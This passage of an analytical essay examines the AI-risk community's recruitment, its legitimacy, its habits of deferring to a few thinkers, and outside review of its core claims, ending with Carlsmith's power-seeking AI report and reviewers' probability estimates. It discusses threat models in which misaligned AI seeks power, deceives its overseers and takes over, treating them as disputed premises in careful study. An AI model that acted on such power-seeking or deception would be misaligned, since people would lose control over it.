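Organisers had two reasons to focus on places where the most promising students were concentrated. First, few experienced people had time to mentor newcomers, and the long conversations that the fidelity model favours take up much of that time. Second, organisers believed that impact varies enormously between people, as in Todd's arithmetic about the person who achieves a hundred times as much as another. If both claims are true, this focus is a sensible use of limited mentoring time.

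This reasoning can be right for each mentor and still leave out most of the talented students. Suppose 2% of students at selective universities would go on to do exceptional work, compared with 0.2% at other universities, but the other universities have twenty times as many students. A mentor who meets 500 students would find about ten exceptional ones at a selective university and one at another university, yet two thirds of all the exceptional students would be at the other universities. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio could be much higher or lower. The argument also assumes that a university's prestige is a good guide to which students will help with AI risk in particular, which is a strong assumption.

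The anonymous critics of 2023 wanted organisers to cover a wider range of universities, and funders to judge a student group by the quality of its plans more than by the prestige of its university. That seems easy to do, at least for groups that students would run themselves without much mentoring. It wouldn't transform the membership, because campus recruitment is only one of the ways people join. Respondents in 2024 had first got involved at an average age of 26.7, and recent joiners at about 28, well past the usual undergraduate age.

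### Who should define the risks

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, made the fullest case about legitimacy. Both were insiders of a kind, since Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that the field grew out of a cluster of ideas that they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs:

- transhumanism, on which there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human, with far longer lives or greater intelligence
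- total utilitarianism, on which people should maximise the total amount of well-being, so that creating more happy people counts as a gain
- strong longtermism, on which the best choice, at least in some situations, is the one with the best expected effects on the far future

Anyone who accepts all three will see a high-technology future full of happy posthumans as enormously valuable, and losing it as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both a humanity that dies out in a nuclear war and one that lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They suspect that few people would put the two in the same category.

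They call the approach an ideal type, a simplified model that real authors fit to varying degrees. The model fits the field's best-known books better than it fits EA's members. In 2024, members were split over longtermism and, on average, doubted that most of the future's value lies in digital minds.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the definition of risk should not be left to people who share this outlook, because what counts as a risk depends on what one values. A transhumanist would see slowing technology down as a threat to their hopes, while someone else would find it reassuring. In their view, vaguer definitions, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's "destruction of humanity's longterm potential", only hide the disagreement. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on what its potential is, but Cremer and Kemp point out that nobody can tell whether humanity is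 safe without some idea of what it stands to lose.

They also respond to the objection that scholars merely explore ideas by pointing to the field's political influence. By 2021, a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks, Boris Johnson had cited Ord, and a London think-tank was bringing the field's advice to government. They borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that would be unlikely to result from a random draw of the population. The field meets this definition, but so does any committee of cardiologists, so the force of the criticism depends largely on how much power the field's members have.

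Cremer and Kemp also worry that the proposed remedies may be dangerous. In his paper on the "vulnerable world", Bostrom considers technologies that would devastate civilisation by default. He describes a remedy in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers watch the feeds and can send in the police. Cremer and Kemp think an aspiring autocrat could make good use of this argument, though they don't accuse Bostrom of wanting tyranny.

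AI is one of Cremer and Kemp's main examples. Ord ranked it as the largest existential risk of the coming century and acknowledged that slowing it down could help, yet he recommended research on aligned AI over delay or a halt. Cremer and Kemp attribute this to either a belief that nobody can stop technology or a desire to have it. They reply that states have shown restraint before, citing a 1976 treaty against environmental warfare that seems to have curtailed research on weather weapons. Their complaint is now dated. In March 2023 FLI called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, so people from the same narrow world could propose a halt without anyone first democratising the field.

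Cremer and Kemp's remedies are nearly unchanged in the book version, *Democratising Risk* (2024). They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of good societies, and to state their moral and factual assumptions openly. They also want the field to adopt methods from disaster research, which examines exposure, vulnerability and the side effects of responses as well as the hazard itself. Above all, they want researchers with more varied beliefs and backgrounds, and policy recommendations that go through deliberative assemblies and win the approval of ordinary citizens.

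### Replies to the paper

The most detailed reply on the EA Forum came from a commenter called Rubi on Cremer's 2021 post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, which is mainly about the pair's trouble getting the paper published. Rubi thought the paper described the techno-utopian approach accurately but was poorly argued, because it took on too much and often asserted claims with only a citation or two as support. Rubi's main example was differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The paper says it is unclear why this would work better than outright bans, but doesn't argue the point further.

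Cremer and Kemp replied that a critique of a whole approach has to be broad, that they were listing open questions as a research agenda does, and that nobody expects the field's founding papers to meet every objection. Rubi answered that they needed to address only the obvious ones. Rubi is right about this. A ban on advanced AI needs the agreement of every country able to build it, whereas one laboratory can develop a safety technique alone, and that difference is central to the dispute. Cremer and Kemp's defence is also hard to reconcile with their abstract, where they write that the approach "advocates for dangerous mitigation strategies". But they have a point about double standards, since the policy Rubi defends had little peer-reviewed support itself.

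Another commenter picked out the paper's question of why a future without industry should seem abhorrent to people who value virtue, freedom or equality, and answered that nearly half of all children would die. A defender said that some moral codes would tolerate such a future. That is true, but anyone appealing to diverse values soon has to deal with facts that most people care about, such as these deaths.

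Rubi also complained that the paper never mentions how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. They can't vote, and they have more at stake than anyone. This is a serious gap in a proposal about the long-term future, but it doesn't favour the existing researchers, because future people didn't appoint them either. The problem is less severe for extinction in the near future, since voters would die too. It gets harder when people alive today would bear the costs and later generations would get most of the benefit. Cremer and Kemp point to evidence that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, for instance about using nuclear weapons, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have backed far-reaching policies. They admit that such surveys are hard to interpret.

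A simpler objection is that research doesn't have to be representative to be right. Cremer and Kemp effectively concede this, writing that representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". They argue that relying on a single uncommon outlook is risky when nobody knows which outlook is correct. For AI, the objection holds on some questions but not others. Whether a misaligned system could kill everyone is a factual question, and nearly everybody agrees that it would be bad, so a vote adds little. But AI researchers have no special authority on how much surveillance to accept, or how long to postpone a cure for cancer to lower the risk.

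### Whether diverse groups reason better

Cremer and Kemp have one argument that applies even to the factual questions. They cite work by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page as showing that a diverse group will be more accurate than a less diverse one, even if its members are individually less accurate. If that were generally true, selecting the cleverest people from the best universities would be a mistake even if accuracy were the only goal.

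In a simulation that Hong and Page published in 2004, artificial problem-solvers search for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value. Each solver has a rule that sets the three distances it checks ahead, such as 2, 7 and 11 points. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its steps helps. In a team, when one solver gets stuck, the next continues from the same point. Teams drawn at random did slightly better on average than teams of the individually best solvers. The best solvers tended to have similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places.

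They also proved that, given a large enough pool of solvers, a sufficiently large random team will beat an equally large team of the best individuals. The proof assumes that no solver ever makes things worse, that none always finds the best point, and that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best point, another can improve on it.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial. The pool can contain many copies of each solver, so if it is large enough, the "best" team consists entirely of copies of the single best solver and gets stuck wherever that solver does. The random team is large enough to contain every kind of solver, and the assumptions already guarantee that one of them can always take the next step. Thompson also thought it inappropriate to equate quantities in a model like this with human attributes.

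Her objection shows that the theorem is not evidence about people. The simulation is more interesting, but its result depends on the values being random. If the values of neighbouring points are unrelated, a solver that does well on one circle has little advantage on another. The philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) tried smoother landscapes, on which skill carries over better, and found that teams of the best solvers could then come out ahead.

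Hong and Page's model also differs from AI risk estimation in that its solvers recognise a better answer as soon as they see it. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe can't do that, so the accuracy of their average estimate matters instead. Page has also popularised a different mathematical result that covers this case. The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members' estimates minus the variance of those estimates.

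Suppose the true value is 100. If two people both guess 90, their average has a squared error of 100. If one guesses 90 and the other 110, each is still off by 10, but their average is exactly right. If a third person then guesses 40, the group becomes more diverse, but its average falls to 80, for a squared error of 400. Diversity helps when it comes from people who are about as accurate as the rest and wrong in different ways. The formula gives no reason to think that diversity generally beats ability.

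Studies of real groups have also had mixed results. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave a range of tasks to 699 people in small groups and found that some groups did consistently better than others. Members' individual intelligence predicted a group's performance only weakly. Groups did better if members were good at reading other people's feelings and took turns in conversation, and if they included more women, apparently because women scored higher on reading feelings. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran similar experiments and found that individual intelligence explained most of the difference between groups. Lukas Wallrich and colleagues (2024) did a meta-analysis of over 600 reports and found that demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity were all correlated with better team performance, but the correlations were below 0.1, so each accounts for less than 1% of the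 variation. The correlations were somewhat stronger for complex or creative tasks, which surely include thinking about AI risk.

Forecasting research supports selecting people on ability when that ability has been measured. In a tournament that a US intelligence agency funded from 2011, the Good Judgment Project scored its volunteers over a season of about a hundred questions, then put roughly the top 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into teams. These teams comfortably beat ordinary ones. The AI risk community had no such scores when it was recruiting, and an Oxford degree or a shared outlook is a much poorer guide to who will be right.

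## Whether people deferred too much to a few thinkers

Nobody who works on AI risk can check everything they rely on. A grantmaker would need to understand machine learning, economics and international politics, and would still have a deadline to meet. Some deference was unavoidable, so the complaint has to be about how much people deferred, to whom, and whether they knew they were doing it. Cremer described a movement that revered a dozen men, but members had been arguing about deference for years before she wrote.

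### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argued for far more deference than most people practise. He wrote that, on almost any question, a person's credence (their degree of belief, expressed as a probability) should be whatever an idealised group of experts would settle on, and that their own opinion should count for no more than that of any other equally capable person.

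His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one tree. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An onlooker who knows only this should say 60%, because over thousands of such trees the midpoint will have a smaller error than either estimate. Adam should say 60% too. He knows why he finds the leaf shapes convincing, but his 80% already reflects that, so leaning back towards it would count his own reasons twice. If Beatrice knew much more than Adam, he should move nearly all the way to her view.

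Lewis also thought that most people who believe they have found an exception are wrong. Experts have usually heard the objection already, and showing that they are biased doesn't help unless the objector is less biased. He compared even gifted contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bets do better than chance but still mostly fail.

This is hard to apply to AI risk because people disagree about who the experts are, and two of Lewis's examples show why. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have ruled out a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was coming. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists, perhaps because believers are more likely to take up the subject. AI safety researchers could be like the physicists, who knew something the explosives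 specialists had missed, or they could be like the philosophers of religion, since people who find AI risk silly rarely make a career of studying it. To decide which comparison fits, people have to assess the arguments themselves, which deference was supposed to make unnecessary.

Lewis's essay is therefore a poor defence of deferring to the movement's own leaders. Taken strictly, its argument would have required members to give a lot of weight to scientists who had never heard of the movement. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this problem in 2020, complaining that a discussion of deference on the EA Forum had considered only deference to other EAs.

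### The case for thinking it through

Yudkowsky made the opposite case in the same year in *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argued that whether people should expect to do something unusually well depends on incentives. It is very hard to beat the stock market, because anybody who notices a wrong price can make money by correcting it. A central banker who sets a better interest rate doesn't get richer, so a policy can last for years after competent people see that it is bad. Yudkowsky had sided with critics of the Bank of Japan's monetary policy, and thought events had proved them right. He had also treated his wife's winter depression with far more lamps than the usual therapy involves. He wanted people to judge case by case, from how an institution works, whether it is likely to get the answer right, and to check their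 judgment against the results whenever they can.

Lewis replied in the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty* that this view holds only if expert groups fail fairly often and people like Yudkowsky can tell when. He wanted a track record showing that they can tell, and thought that rationalists had one big win, on AI, and little else. He found the examples in the book weak, partly because Yudkowsky had taken the argument about Japan from a recognised authority. A commenter on Yudkowsky's side thought that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record. Yudkowsky saw early that advanced AI would matter enormously, which is a reason to read him, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 99%.

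Yudkowsky's argument doesn't support deferring to Yudkowsky either. A critic could apply his method to the AI risk community itself, where for years a few donors paid for most of the work and nobody made money by showing that the central claims were wrong. By his reasoning, an outsider might spot a mistake there that the insiders have missed.

Most people in the movement were somewhere between these positions. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, thought it was fine to act on an argument without having verified every step, as long as people knew which steps they were taking on trust. He compared this to using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user who hasn't yet proved a step can type "sorry", and Lean will accept that step and check the rest. Shlegeris wanted people to know where the sorrys were in their own case for working on AI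 safety. Someone who has written down that they believe a step because Bostrom says so can still believe it, but now knows what would change their mind. Years earlier, Shlegeris had been convinced by a sketch of an argument, and only later noticed how much it left out, such as whether AI systems would gain power gradually or all at once.

He also recalled that his student group at Stanford had been sceptical in 2015 of what EA organisations thought, and said the student members he met in 2020 seemed less so. He suspected that this was because EA now presented itself more consistently, with longtermism clearly dominant, whereas the open disagreements of 2015 had kept it obvious that somebody had to be wrong. But he wasn't sure that the change was real, and he thought that learning about AI safety had become much easier in the meantime, thanks to better explanations, a newsletter and a podcast.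 *Deference Culture in EA* (Joey, 2022) reports frequent conversations with highly involved members who still deferred about which cause to work on and which career to choose. Both accounts are impressions from talking to many members, with no counts to support them.

*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) distinguishes between adopting a view because you think someone else is better placed to know and going along with a decision because someone else is in charge. A software engineer, for example, might follow the lead designer's plan while thinking it slightly worse than her own. Cotton-Barratt thought EA was too reluctant to ask for this second kind of deference. A group whose leaders won't say "do it this way because I'm running the project" still has to coordinate, and it tends to do so by pressing people to believe that the plan is right. He would have preferred people to work on agendas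 they only half believed in. If he was right, employers who insisted on value-alignment were relying on shared belief to coordinate people when they could have used managers' authority, and this made everyone's judgement worse.

On questions of fact, he recommended deferring early in learning an established subject, or when a good answer matters and the person doesn't plan to master the topic. He left out fields that don't yet have agreed measures of progress, because he was less sure what to advise there. His examples included the choice between causes, and AI safety at the time was arguably another such field. He also warned about long chains of people deferring to others who are themselves deferring. People at the end of the chain can't question the person who first had the idea, and it becomes hard to tell how many people reached it independently.

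### When agreement stops being evidence

How much this matters is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity equally well, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. If each estimate has an error variance of *v*, their average has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Independent estimates would achieve the same accuracy with a smaller number of people:

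effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation of errors | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of a hundred people's estimates is about as accurate as the average of 4.8 independent ones, and recruiting more insiders cannot raise this number above 5. Adding one equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's would raise it to 5.8. An outsider whose typical error is twice as large would still add 0.25, which is more than any number of additional insiders could. To get the full benefit of the equally accurate outsider, the group would have to give them about a sixth of the total weight, but weighting everyone equally would give them less than a hundredth.

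The formula assumes that people form their estimates separately but share some mistakes. People who watch each other can also go wrong through what economists call an information cascade. Suppose people decide one after another whether a claim is true. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people chose but not why. Anyone who finds the case evenly balanced follows their own evidence.

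The first person follows their own evidence because they have nothing else to go on. The second does the same, since their evidence either agrees with the first person's choice or leaves them torn. If the first two make the same choice, the third can infer two pieces of evidence for it and has at most one against it, so they make that choice too, whatever their own evidence says. Their choice therefore reveals nothing about their evidence, which leaves the fourth person in the same position, and everyone after them. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the third person.

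A given pair are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The other 42% of the time they disagree and cancel out. So the group settles on the wrong answer with probability 9/58, or about 15.5%, and growing to a thousand people doesn't make it more reliable. If 101 people instead each voted on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 votes.

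Deferring is reasonable for each person in this example, because joining the crowd is right 84.5% of the time and following one's own evidence is right only 70% of the time. But the group loses the evidence that each person who defers would have contributed. Lewis warned that if everyone left the thinking to others, nobody would discover anything new.

A commenter on his essay found a milder version of the same conflict in an unpublished simulation. Members of a crowd take turns guessing a cow's weight, and each guess combines a fresh observation with the average of the earlier guesses. Individual guesses were most accurate when that average counted for about 78% of each guess, but the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

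### Reporting independent impressions

The usual remedy is for people to report their independent impressions separately from what they believe after listening to everyone else. In the cascade, if the first eleven people announced their private evidence, the twelfth would see a majority that is right 92% of the time, more often than the crowd they would otherwise have followed. Lewis recommends the practice and gives an example of what happens without it. Adam's own view is 80%, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%. Beatrice has moved halfway towards Adam and now reports 60%. The three reports therefore average 60%, while the independent views average only 53%, because the reports count Adam's view one and a half times.

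Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, commenting on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, thought that people should state both their own view and the view they reach after taking everyone else's into account. She worried that calls for modesty would in practice push people to state only the second, which is less useful to hear, and she rarely saw anyone outside the EA and rationalist communities try to separate the two. Other commenters traced the distinction to a 2008 blog post by Hal Finney. So the movement knew about the problem before its critics raised it and had a better vocabulary for it than most professions do.

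People in the cascade model see only each other's choices, but people who discuss AI risk can also hear the reasons, and one good argument can undo a consensus that rests on two early opinions. The models also leave out that some people know more than others. Correlated estimates don't always mean correlated errors, since two astronomers can agree about the date of an eclipse because they are both right. Nobody can measure how far errors about AI catastrophe are correlated without knowing the true risk.

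Reporting impressions also solves only one of the two problems. It stops people from counting the same opinion twice, but those who learned the subject from the same three books will have similar impressions even if they report them honestly. Fidelity norms probably reduce the first problem and worsen the second. A long conversation passes on the reasons along with the conclusion, which makes a blind cascade less likely, but it also passes on any mistakes in those reasons.

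### The argument over Yudkowsky's estimates

In 2022 the debate turned to Yudkowsky. That April, he published a post about "death with dignity", which treated it as virtually certain that misaligned AI would kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, responded in June with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). He thought that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his probabilities no more weight than those of any other smart person who had studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage. He worried that exaggerated fear would lead funders to neglect other risks, make people miserable and make the community look like a cult.

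Garfinkel's evidence was a set of six examples, which he called cherry-picked. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI that surpassed humans around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding the key insights and needing little computing power, whereas progress since then has used enormous amounts of computing power and data. Two more examples concern arguments for AI risk that Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had greatly overrated. The last is that, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the earlier misses into account.

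A list of somebody's worst predictions can correct an impression that they are hardly ever wrong, though it can't show how often they are wrong. Garfinkel had met people who thought Yudkowsky was almost the only person able to think clearly about alignment. In later reflections, Garfinkel conceded that he had barely argued for his central claim, because he never weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and originality. He also said he might drop one of the examples. But he still thought Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

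He also offered evidence that people were deferring. The April post caused a great stir although it contained no substantial new arguments, and he couldn't imagine the same post having nearly as much effect if anyone else had written it. This is suggestive, but the stir doesn't show that people agreed with the post. They might reasonably have been upset to learn that a founder of their field had given up hope, even if their own estimates didn't change.

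Ngo, who wrote the most forceful reply, agreed that a number of people were giving Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he called the post's conclusion "transparently false". In his view, Yudkowsky was among the best few thinkers in the world on a very hard subject, and most others had a cleaner record only because they had never made big claims. Ngo thought people mainly need help deciding which ideas to take seriously, and need exact probabilities less. He preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give the corrected view a lot of weight. He also argued that judging people by calibration rewards those who quietly repeat the consensus, which would produce the kind of chain that worried Garfinkel.

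Garfinkel answered that an innovative thinker may not be a reliable source of probabilities, and that the community had long since decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know how large the risk was. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, supported him with an example. If Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%, then work to stop an engineered pandemic from ending humanity matters only in the one world in 10,000 where AI doesn't end it first. Somebody who puts the chance at 50% would think the work matters in half of all worlds, and so would value it 5,000 times as much.

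Ngo replied by reworking another of Shah's examples, about whether to fund an organisation dedicated to solving Yudkowsky's health problems. Ngo argued that the organisation's value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research agenda are right. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and everyone else is 10% sure, then halving his figure for overconfidence and giving the result 30% of the weight yields 20.5%. That is about twice the figure a funder who ignored him would use, and a factor of two rarely changes a decision about a grant. Ngo also objected to taking Yudkowsky's views one at a time, because a person who adopts his estimate of the danger should also adopt his doubts about whether money can do much to reduce it.

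The two calculations differ mainly in how completely the funder defers. If Shah's funder gives a 30% weight to Yudkowsky's uncorrected 99.99% chance of doom and a 70% weight to their own 50%, their estimated chance of avoiding doom falls from 50% to 35%, and pandemic work loses less than a third of its value. The factor of 5,000 appears only if they adopt his number outright. So partial deference to an overconfident expert does limited damage. The people most at risk are those who adopt the whole view, probably newcomers with no opinion of their own to average it with. Garfinkel was also most concerned about them.

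### How far people in the field disagree

If everyone had deferred to the same few thinkers, their opinions should be similar. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR.AI, a research organisation, between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. He asked them to give their own views and avoid deferring to others, so he collected something close to independent impressions.

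McLean found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, and concluded that outsiders may think the field more united than it is. Seven people expected human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or humans gradually losing influence. People also disagreed about what the community had got wrong.

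Several of the interviewees' complaints match the critics'. Four of the 17 thought that people in AI safety didn't think enough for themselves. One of them, the researcher Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship", and another suspected that many people defer without realising it. Eight called the community too insular. Nine thought that it had relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments, chiefly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. These numbers are high given that nobody prompted the interviewees with a list of faults. However, the question did ask for mistakes, so it was bound to bring out complaints.

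McLean chose people partly for diversity of opinion and partly because he could reach them. Nobody from MIRI was available, which left a large gap in the sample, since the people most likely to defend Yudkowsky were missing while others criticised his institute. By 2023 language models had given researchers something to experiment on, and interest in the subject had grown rapidly. Half the experts McLean interviewed criticised the founders' style of argument, so the field wasn't overly deferential to them by then, but it could have been in 2018.

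More recent estimates also vary widely. Before CEA's 2026 summit for leaders of the field, 59 attendees estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and the middle half between 14% and 50%. They also disagreed about priorities. Those who expected AI to be able to automate nearly all jobs by 2032 tended to want more resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later tended to want fewer.

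Someone who answered 25% hadn't simply adopted Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but the figures are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. One researcher objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a cluster of ideas, recommended memos by some of its central figures, and then polled them. An organiser answered that many guests had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. But the invitations matter more than the memos, since anyone who thought the risk was 1% was unlikely to be invited. People can also adopt someone else's question and still disagree about the probability. As Ngo said, deference mostly affects which ideas people take seriously, and a survey about the same few scenarios can't detect that.

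CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* (2026) polled a panel of 14 researchers and then the wider community, which cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements. CaML works on making AI systems compassionate. The poll used a scale from −5 to +5, on which evenly spread answers would have a standard deviation of about 3.2. The panel's answers were that spread out on whether work to prevent astronomical amounts of suffering now matters more than work on existential risk. The wider community's answers had a standard deviation of 3.1 on whether AI safety neglects the suffering of animals and other non-humans. In the community, 84% of voters agreed that deceptive AI systems will evade tools for reading their inner workings, while the panel was almost evenly divided. As a commenter complained, perhaps a third to a half of the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, so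 the panel is a poor guide to what typical alignment researchers think.

Researchers also misjudge one another's views. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers overestimated how likely their colleagues thought alignment research was to speed up dangerous progress. They also overestimated how highly the community valued intelligence and underestimated how highly it valued softer skills. Because of such errors, someone who defers to what they think the field believes may adopt a view that few people in it hold.

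Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a wider group of 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation, and the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. This could be because people worry once they understand the arguments, as an insider might conclude, or because people who find the arguments weak on first hearing have little reason to learn the vocabulary. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

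## Whether core claims about AI risk escaped outside review

An expert who has never heard of instrumental convergence can't have checked the arguments that rely on it. Outside review needs someone who knows the subject and doesn't depend on the community for money or status. That person also has to read the full argument and publish its flaws where its defenders will feel obliged to reply.

The dispute is about three claims:

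- misalignment: advanced AI may pursue goals that its makers did not intend
- takeover: such a system may gain decisive power, too quickly for people to correct the mistake
- priority: a catastrophe of this kind is likely enough for AI risk to outrank other causes

Computer scientists and philosophers can review the claims about misalignment and takeover. The claim that AI risk should take priority also depends on how likely other disasters are, what anyone can do about them and how much future people count, so no single discipline could have reviewed it.

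### The classic arguments up to 2020

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, told an EA conference in London that very little writing explained how an AI accident could derail civilisation, mostly Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays and a handful of shorter pieces with similar concerns. There was even less written criticism, he said. Many experts had been dismissive, but hardly any had gone through the argument point by point to show where it failed.

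In the usual scenario, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else. Its designers give it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to pursue that goal. Garfinkel found this hard to reconcile with real machine learning. He argued that nobody had shown such jumps were likely. He also pointed out that developers don't build a capable system and then type in a goal, since the training that makes a system capable also shapes what it does. And machines had already learned to do things that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces, so he didn't see why human preferences should be much harder to learn. The last objection is weaker than the others, because a system could learn what people want without being motivated to provide it.

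He still thought AI was one of the better areas to work in, and he accepted that safety researchers might have stronger arguments that they hadn't published. But he didn't expect outsiders to correct the community if it drifted, because sceptical AI researchers wouldn't take the time and non-experts were afraid of sounding ignorant. He suggested watching whether interest in AI stayed constant while the reasons people gave for it kept changing, which would be a warning sign.

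A forum reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, put it more bluntly: "We have no good critics." Machine learning researchers like Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments were so obviously misguided that they saw no point in engaging further. So the lack of review of the classic arguments was partly the outsiders' doing, which makes the community less to blame but leaves the arguments no better tested.

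By 2020 Garfinkel no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. In an online question session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he said that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he wasn't sure what. He remembered longtermists a few years earlier thinking that the risk was very high, that advanced AI would probably arrive soon and suddenly, and that every existing criticism was weak. Average views had since become calmer. He didn't think new evidence could explain the whole change, because many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared a decade earlier, and some had. He accepted that the calmer views might be mistaken instead, in which case the community had gone wrong more recently.

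Participants in the session disagreed about this history. One objected that LessWrong users had noticed many of the flaws, and linked to his own posts as proof. Garfinkel agreed, and said Robin Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. Another participant remembered staff at key organisations saying in 2017 that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture. He also recalled sharing an office for months with people whose views he thought were badly wrong, without ever discussing the disagreement with them. Rohin Shah said his own memories were closer to Garfinkel's.

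These accounts can all be true. Criticism existed, but it was scattered across old posts and private conversations, and a newcomer who had read the famous book could not easily find it.

### Carlsmith's report and its reviewers

In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, published the long version that Garfinkel had asked for. He posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* publicly and invited comments. He broke the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

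Open Philanthropy also asked people to review the draft. Twelve reviewers let it publish their comments and estimates, while an academic economist declined to make their review public. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities because even these are more informative than words like "plausible". Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review in which 21 superforecasters took part.

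| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power with serious effects | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
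| Humanity as a whole loses power | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

Nate Soares of MIRI combined several premises, so his answers appear only in the first and last rows. The row on existential catastrophe leaves out one reviewer who may have misread the question.

The twelve reviewers examined the report critically and found weaknesses in it. Seven of them put the risk below Carlsmith's 5%, and their median was just under 3%. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought people could correct mistakes fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. The philosopher David Wallace suspected that nobody could build such capable agents without first understanding how AI systems come to have goals. If so, very capable systems with badly wrong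 goals are less likely than the report assumes.

Soares objected from the other side that splitting a claim into many steps lowers its estimated probability, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%. Someone who gives each of six premises 90% is committed to only 53% for the whole claim, perhaps without meaning to.

The exercise only partly succeeded as outside review. Carlsmith worked for the field's dominant funder, which also commissioned the reviews, and several reviewers belonged to the same small community. Wallace and an anonymous academic computer scientist seem to have been among the least connected to it. They put the total probability at 2% and below 0.001% respectively, but two people are too few to show that outsiders were generally more sceptical. This careful examination also came late, since Open Philanthropy had begun to take AI risk much more seriously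 by 2016, about five years earlier.

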